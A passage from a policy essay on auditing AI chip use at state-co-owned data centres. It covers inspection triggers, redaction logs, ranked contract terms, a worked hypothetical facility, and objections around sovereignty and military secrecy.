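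Some treaties instead let one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another. In their proposal *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that states have tended not to use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. The United States is the state best placed to demand an inspection of an Emirati data centre, but it supplies the chips and wants Emirati investment.

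#### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. A new international organisation would run a monitoring network that drew on power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and readings that operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the network flagged an anomaly or a member state asked, and would also make routine visits to the most important facilities.

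The proposal builds on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The database records which mechanisms negotiators chose, but not whether they caught violators. The figures support the idea that a large AI treaty would need its own inspectors, but provide no direct evidence that automatic triggers would work.

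The power-grid data could be a weakness at a co-owned data centre, because a state electricity company might supply the readings. Export records are harder for the host to alter because they come from the seller's country, but they don't show who rents the chips, so a barred customer using declared chips might go undetected.

#### The risk of false alarms

An automatic trigger prevents anyone from quietly ignoring an alarm, but it also means that false alarms lead to inspections. If a network checks 200 data centres every day, it makes 73,000 checks a year, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces 73 false alarms. If there are five real violations and the network catches four, only about 5 per cent of its 77 alarms are correct. After a year of mostly unnecessary inspections, governments could reasonably conclude that the trigger was worthless.

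The network could raise an alarm only when two signals, such as power use and network traffic, both indicate a violation. If their errors were independent and each had the same false-alarm rate, a false alarm would occur about once in 14 years. The network would also miss more violations. If each signal detected 80 per cent of them, requiring both would detect 64 per cent. The errors would not be fully independent, however, because a power cut could disturb both readings.

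A host could also cause false alarms on purpose by switching cooling equipment on and off at odd hours. After enough wasted visits, inspectors might raise the alarm threshold or stop coming. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set the threshold.

These problems are easier to manage if the auditor investigates an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty. The auditor could ask for the job records within 24 hours, visit if the records did not explain the reading, and confirm a violation before recommending that the supplier stop shipments. If the host refused the visit, shipments could stop automatically, since a refusal is much harder to dispute than an unusual power reading. The US law on Chinese audits worked in a similar way, because the threatened trading ban depended on inspectors' access rather than on proof of fraud.

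### Redaction logs, deadlines and obstruction reports

A redaction log lists each passage that someone removed, who asked for this, why, and whether it affects the conclusion. For the 20,000-chip data centre, with 3,000 chips reserved for the defence ministry, it might look like this:

| Missing from the public report | Requested by | Reason | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of 40 customers | Operator | Trade secret | None, because the manufacturer has the names |
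| Use of the 3,000 reserved chips | Defence ministry | Military secret | The auditor cannot clear these chips |
| Two days of delivery records | Operator | Building security | Chips may have left without a record |

Assessors already publish parts of such a log. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Sato listed three redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None had affected the conclusions. METR disclosed more in its November assessment of Anthropic, which included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes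 it as essential.

A redaction log can reveal secrets. METR found some redactions hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In such cases the log could record only that a gap exists and whether it matters. A host could also label every redaction "commercially sensitive", so someone the host does not control would need to compare the reasons with the full text. Auditors can make this easier for a host to accept by showing that they keep secrets well. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model.

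The log should cover changes to the auditor's draft as well as deletions. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. In the original, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Publishing both versions lets readers judge whether later changes were corrections or concessions. If both versions of the 1MDB report had been published, readers would have seen the four deletions from the altered one.

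Fixed deadlines limit how long the host can delay the findings. The host might have 14 days to comment on a draft, after which the auditor would send the report to the relying party with any unresolved objections attached. The public version could follow a month later, to leave time for fixing security flaws. The auditor should not need the host's approval for either release, because the host could withhold it to delay the report indefinitely.

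Auditors should also be required to report obstruction, such as a late visa, a locked room or a missing log. Permission to report is weaker, because the host can then blame the auditor for choosing to complain. Suppose auditors meet obstruction in 30 per cent of audits and report it in half of those. When an auditor reports none, there is an 18 per cent chance that obstruction occurred. If a duty to report raises the reporting rate to 95 per cent, that chance falls to 2 per cent.

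The auditor should send these notices within a day or two, while the supplier can still hold back the next delivery. If the host's secrecy law would make a notice illegal, the auditor needs a written exemption before the first chips ship.

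## Terms for a credible audit of a state-co-owned computing facility

The parties should agree on an exemption from secrecy law before delivery, while the supplier can still withhold chips. The table lists ten other terms they should settle by then. Most are based on failures in earlier audits or inspections, and the rule on samples is based on the arithmetic of random checks.

| Term | What the contract would require | The failure behind it |
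|---|---|---|
| Disclosed ownership | The host lists its shares, vetoes, purchase contracts and officials' posts in the facility, the operator and the audit firm | A list of G42's shareholders would not show that its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser |
| Pooled, prepaid fees | Money for several years of audits goes to an outside administrator before delivery | Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors, who passed 65 per cent of violations as compliant |
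| Appointment and removal outside the host's sole control | A panel on which the host has one vote in three hires and dismisses the auditor | 1MDB replaced two audit firms that had asked for evidence |
| A capped right to reject inspectors | The host may turn down two of 20 candidates a year | Iran removed about a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors |
| Access agreed in advance | Inspectors hold year-long visas and can enter any hall at two hours' notice | Visa requests warned the Moscow laboratory, which then destroyed samples |
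| Inspector-chosen samples | A joint random draw from the manufacturer's serial numbers decides which chips to examine | A host that picks the racks can hide every altered chip |
| Jointly authenticated devices | Both sides dismantle random copies, and the installed device signs its readings | Someone rewrote the Moscow laboratory's database, and American spies reportedly bugged UN equipment in Iraq |
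| A second auditor | A firm from another country checks the work independently | US inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined in China and Hong Kong |
| Publication by a fixed date | The supplier gets the report after 14 days and the public a month later, without the host's approval | Malaysia kept the 1MDB audit report secret for two years |
| A stated consequence for refusal | Deliveries stop automatically if the host blocks a visit for ten days | The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to refer Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council |

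Some of these terms have counterparts in a draft treaty to limit the size of AI training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to carry chips out, but a customer who rents them from abroad could disconnect within minutes. To catch that customer, inspectors need records that the operator cannot change later, for example because it sends a fingerprint of them abroad every day.

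The draft treaty also lets the inspected state approve the inspectors, with no limit on refusals. In the earlier example of 12 engineers, rejecting all four specialists cut the average detection rate to 30 per cent. If the state could reject only one specialist, the rate would be 46 per cent.

### An invented facility

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 AI chips. The chips cost $3 billion, and the whole site is worth $5 billion. The host's sovereign fund owns 40 per cent. A foreign cloud company runs the site and owns the rest with private investors. The chip supplier's home government bars companies with a parent in certain countries from using the chips. One of the operator's customers is a reseller, and one of the reseller's clients secretly has such a parent. That client uses 600 of the chips.

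The site is invented, but its size is realistic. In November 2026 the United States agreed to authorise up to 100,000 advanced chips for Qatar's national AI company by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal sets conditions on physical and remote access and on customer identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance, but the announcement mentions neither an outside auditor nor a penalty for refusing a visit. The ban on a class of user resembles a US rule from the same month. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes that rule as bringing much more scrutiny to chip sales to third-party data centres abroad.

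### The audit year under weak terms

In January the operator asks three firms to bid, and the host's industry ministry approves one that earns half its income from state-owned companies. The operator will pay $1 million at the start and another $1 million when it receives the final report. The firm proposes eight engineers. The ministry turns down the two with experience tracing company owners and gives no reason.

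The engineers' visas take three weeks, so the operator knows their April arrival date well in advance. It shows them three of the four halls and says the fourth is under repair. They count the chips they can see and take a copy of the operator's customer list. The barred client's work runs in the fourth hall, and the reseller appears on the list as an ordinary local company.

In June one engineer notes in the draft that the reseller's invoices go to an address that a barred company also uses. The operator and the sovereign fund ask for stronger evidence, which only the operator could supply. By then the audit firm is discussing a larger contract with the ministry. Its final report, in October, recommends "better customer records". The supplier takes this as a clean report and ships more chips.

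Nobody ordered the firm to hide anything, and every sentence in the report is true. An investigator who later read it would struggle to prove misconduct.

### The same year under strong terms

The parties sign the contract before the first shipment. The manufacturer pays a levy of 0.5 per cent, or $15 million, to an administrator in a third country. The money covers two auditors for six years at a combined $2.5 million a year. The host and the supplier's government each name one member of the appointment panel, and those two choose a chair from elsewhere. The host discloses its interests, which rules out the firm that depends on state contracts. The host rejects two of the 20 proposed inspectors and grants the others visas for the year.

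In March the inspectors arrive at two hours' notice. They seal the racks, count the chips and examine 300 at random for tampering. To check the customers, they pick 500 random combinations of chip and hour from the past year's job records and trace who paid for each. The barred client uses 0.6 per cent of the chips. If it uses them all year, the chance that at least one pick catches its work is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

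Three of the draws lead to the reseller. The operator's contract requires the reseller to identify its clients, and the auditor traces one client's shareholders to a barred parent company. The second auditor traces the same draws without seeing the first auditor's answers and reaches the same company.

On 1 June the draft goes to the operator and one ministry official, but not to the sovereign fund. The operator argues that the parent sold its shares in January. The auditor finds no payment for the shares and attaches the operator's objection to the report, which goes to the supplier and the export-control office on 15 June. The public version appears a month later, without the client's name and with a log of everything removed.

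The size of the penalty affects whether the host cooperates. If a violation permanently ended chip deliveries and halved the site's value, the sovereign fund would lose $1 billion, and the host might prefer to block the visit and negotiate. The contract therefore sets a lighter penalty, a one-month delay to the next delivery, for a violation that the operator corrects within ten days. Blocking the auditor stops all deliveries until the inspection takes place, so the host loses less by letting the auditor in.

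A lighter penalty might also tempt operators to take on barred customers and drop them when caught. The penalty should rise sharply for a second violation.

### What a clean report would be worth

The earlier formula for clean reports can put rough numbers on the difference. Assume a 10 per cent chance of a violation before the audit and a detection rate of 95 per cent. Under weak terms the auditor suppresses half of its findings, and under strong terms 5 per cent:

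- Weak: 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.0525, and 0.0525 / (0.0525 + 0.9) = 5.5 per cent
- Strong: 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.00975, and 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.9) = 1.1 per cent

A clean report under weak terms still lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 10 to 5.5 per cent, while one under strong terms lowers it by nearly nine-tenths.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The table changes one input at a time.

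| Change | Chance of a violation after a clean report, weak terms | Strong terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Prior chance of a violation 5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Prior chance of a violation 20% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Detection rate 76% | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Detection rate 100% | 5.3% | 0.6% |

Suppression has the largest effect of the inputs that a contract can change. Cutting it from 50 to 5 per cent lowers the result by 4.4 percentage points, whereas perfect detection under weak terms lowers it by 0.2 points. Doubling the prior roughly doubles the result, but the prior depends mainly on the operator and its customers. Strong terms could lower the prior by making violations riskier.

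The detection rate is the figure most open to doubt. The random draw has a 95 per cent chance of selecting the barred client, but the auditor must then identify the client's real owner. If the auditor succeeds four times in five, the detection rate is 76 per cent, and even under strong terms the chance of a violation after a clean report is 3 per cent. Once suppression is low, spending on financial investigators may do more good than spending on further safeguards against the host.

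### Which terms matter most

A finding reaches the supplier only if inspectors get in, look in the right place and can report without the host's permission. If each step works nine times in ten, the supplier learns of 73 per cent of violations. If one step works only one time in ten, that share falls to 8 per cent, and it would be only 10 per cent even if the other two always worked. The terms that protect these three steps therefore take priority.

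| Rank | Term | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated consequence for refusal | Nothing |
| 2 | Access agreed in advance | Nothing |
| 3 | Inspector-chosen samples | A check of every chip and customer |
| 4 | Publication by a fixed date | Nothing, for the supplier's copy; the public version matters less |
| 5 | Appointment and removal outside the host's sole control | A second auditor whom the host cannot dismiss |
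| 6 | Disclosed ownership | Outside research into the host's ties, at greater cost |
| 7 | Pooled, prepaid fees | An inspectorate with a secure budget of its own |
| 8 | Second auditor | Frequent, unannounced back-checks |
| 9 | Jointly authenticated devices | Inspectors who stay on site |
| 10 | Capped right to reject inspectors | A large pool of equally skilled inspectors |

The first four are indispensable. The consequence for refusal ranks highest because a host that can refuse without penalty can take back every other promise. The order of the other six is a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested them separately.

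One safeguard can replace another only in some cases. A host-appointed auditor is tolerable if a second, independent auditor has the same access, but not if the second only reads the first one's files. On-site inspectors can make up for weak monitoring devices, and Scher and colleagues would rely on continuing physical access at first because monitoring technology is immature. As a fallback, their treaty requires the operator to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot determine.

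The priority of these terms depends on the state's stake. If the sovereign fund held 5 per cent of the site without votes, a finding that halved the site's value would cost it $125 million instead of $1 billion. Keeping drafts away from the fund would then matter less, but inspectors would need visas just as much. If the state holds a golden share, it should give up in writing any veto over the auditor's appointment. If the state owns the whole site, there is no private shareholder to notice pressure on the auditor, so the second auditor becomes more important. If the government has promised to buy computing time, it is one of the customers under audit, and the parties need to agree how inspectors will check its use.

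### Selling the stake instead

A host could remove part of the conflict by selling its shares. In the earlier example of a data centre earning $100 million a year, a sale would cut the host's loss from an adverse audit from $26 million a year to $10 million. The host would still control visas, and it might still want the site to succeed for its economic plans. A sale can therefore replace the rules that keep the sovereign fund away from the audit, but not the rules on access, samples or reporting.

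It is also expensive. If buyers knew the fund had to sell its $2 billion stake by a deadline and offered 10 per cent less, the fund would lose $200 million, enough to pay both auditors for 80 years.

The United States is trying a version of this by setting a deadline for G42 and Core42 to become American companies. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Just Security expects this to give the US government more oversight of the company. Relying parties in other countries might be less reassured, because American officials would be supervising an American company with a large American investment to protect.

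The contract should define any such requirement in terms of votes, board seats and buy-back rights as well as shareholding. A company could sell 51 per cent of its shares and still let the old owner keep most of the votes, appoint the chair or buy the shares back later.

Changing the operator is less drastic. Under the Qatar deal, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips will go to data centres that US companies operate. That gives American officials a claim to the operators' records, but not a right to enter the buildings.

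### Three objections

#### Sovereignty

A host may reply that no state should have to admit foreigners, at two hours' notice, to a building it partly owns. Belfield anticipates a related complaint about selling advanced chips only to countries that pass inspections. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty consider it unfair to divide the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not. Large chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent a similar division.

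The usual answer is that the host agrees to the terms as a buyer and can end the audits by giving up future deliveries. This is fair if the host can buy comparable chips elsewhere. If a handful of allied countries control the supply, the host's consent is less free, and it has a stronger claim to a share in writing the rules. Its seat on the panel and its right to attach objections to the report partly meet that claim, but they do not justify exempting the supplier's own data centres from inspection.

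#### Military secrecy

According to Harack and colleagues, the openness that proves a state's compliance may also make it less safe. They regard this trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A host at war has particular reason to fear that an audit might help an attacker. Just Security reports that Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and that by August 2026 Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

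Much of this risk is avoidable. Inspectors can leave floor plans on site, and they can trace a reseller's clients without a map of the building. For sensitive facilities, Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and rely more on automated checks. This would give a host a reason to call every hall sensitive, so the contract should name the sensitive areas before the chips arrive.

Separating military work from the rest is safer. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The host could put 5,000 military chips in another building with its own power and network, and the auditor could then clear the other 95,000. The supplier would still have to decide whether to sell 5,000 chips that nobody will inspect.

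The objection holds if the armed forces and commercial customers share the same machines. An auditor could not confirm that no barred customer was using them without learning something about the military's use, and the host could reasonably refuse to allow that.

#### Powerful states

The countries with the most chips may never accept these terms. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

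Scher and colleagues try to keep the United States and China in their proposed treaty by making them the first members of the council that would run it. Every challenge inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres or a friend's. For example, the United States could veto an inspection of the invented facility if an American company ran it. The two countries would also pay for the system, through contributions that the council sets.

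Still, powerful states have accepted intrusive inspections when their rivals accepted them too. The 1991 START treaty limited US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and compliance was verified through hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Without a similar bargain over AI, the ten terms are realistic mainly for countries that import their chips. An audit there can still answer a supplier's question about a barred customer, but it cannot show whether the most powerful states are keeping an AI agreement.

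### Why would a host agree?

#### Reciprocal inspection

The supplier's government could let the host's engineers inspect a comparable data centre in its own country. This would answer the complaint about double standards and show the host what an inspection does and does not reveal. It would also discourage the supplier's government from demanding access it would be reluctant to grant itself.

Reciprocal inspection works best when each side fears what the other might be hiding, as Argentina and Brazil did. A Gulf state probably has little interest in who rents chips in Virginia, so the right to find out would give it little reason to open its own site. The United States and China have far more reason to want to inspect each other's data centres, but they also have more secrets to protect.

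Another problem is that a cap on inspections favours countries with many data centres. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That is enough to inspect every site in a country with 15 large data centres, but only 5 per cent of the sites in a country with 400. Two friendly governments might also inspect each other leniently, which is a reason to keep the second auditor.

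#### Conditional chip supply

A host that wants chips has a more direct reason to agree, provided they arrive in batches. If the 100,000 chips came in four equal deliveries, each dependent on a completed audit, the supplier could withhold 75,000 after the first delivery and 25,000 after the third. After the fourth, it could withhold only replacements and upgrades.

Those may be enough for a host with large ambitions. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them within years or even months, and that a developer without the latest chips cannot compete at the frontier. A host that only wants to run government services on the chips it already has could go much longer without new ones.

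Withholding chips also encourages hosts to smuggle them, develop their own or buy from a rival supplier. In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was small-scale and that home-grown chips were years if not decades away. The reports that tens of thousands of chips are missing from Megaspeed's data centres cast some doubt on the judgement about smuggling. Gulf investors are also keeping other options open. Aramco, for instance, has invested in the French quantum computing company Pasqal.

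A chip could be made to depend on the supplier after delivery, for example by slowing down or stopping unless its digital certificate is regularly renewed. This would solve the problem of the fourth batch, but the host would have to run public services on machines that a foreign government could switch off in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce the host's fear of this but not remove it.

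The supplier's government may also drop its conditions, as the United States did for G42 in July 2026. A host that expects similar treatment has little reason to accept strict terms now. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control essential steps in making advanced chips, so an agreement among those governments could require joint consent for any exemption. No single government could then waive the audit in exchange for something else it wanted, although any of the five could hold up an exemption that a host had earned.
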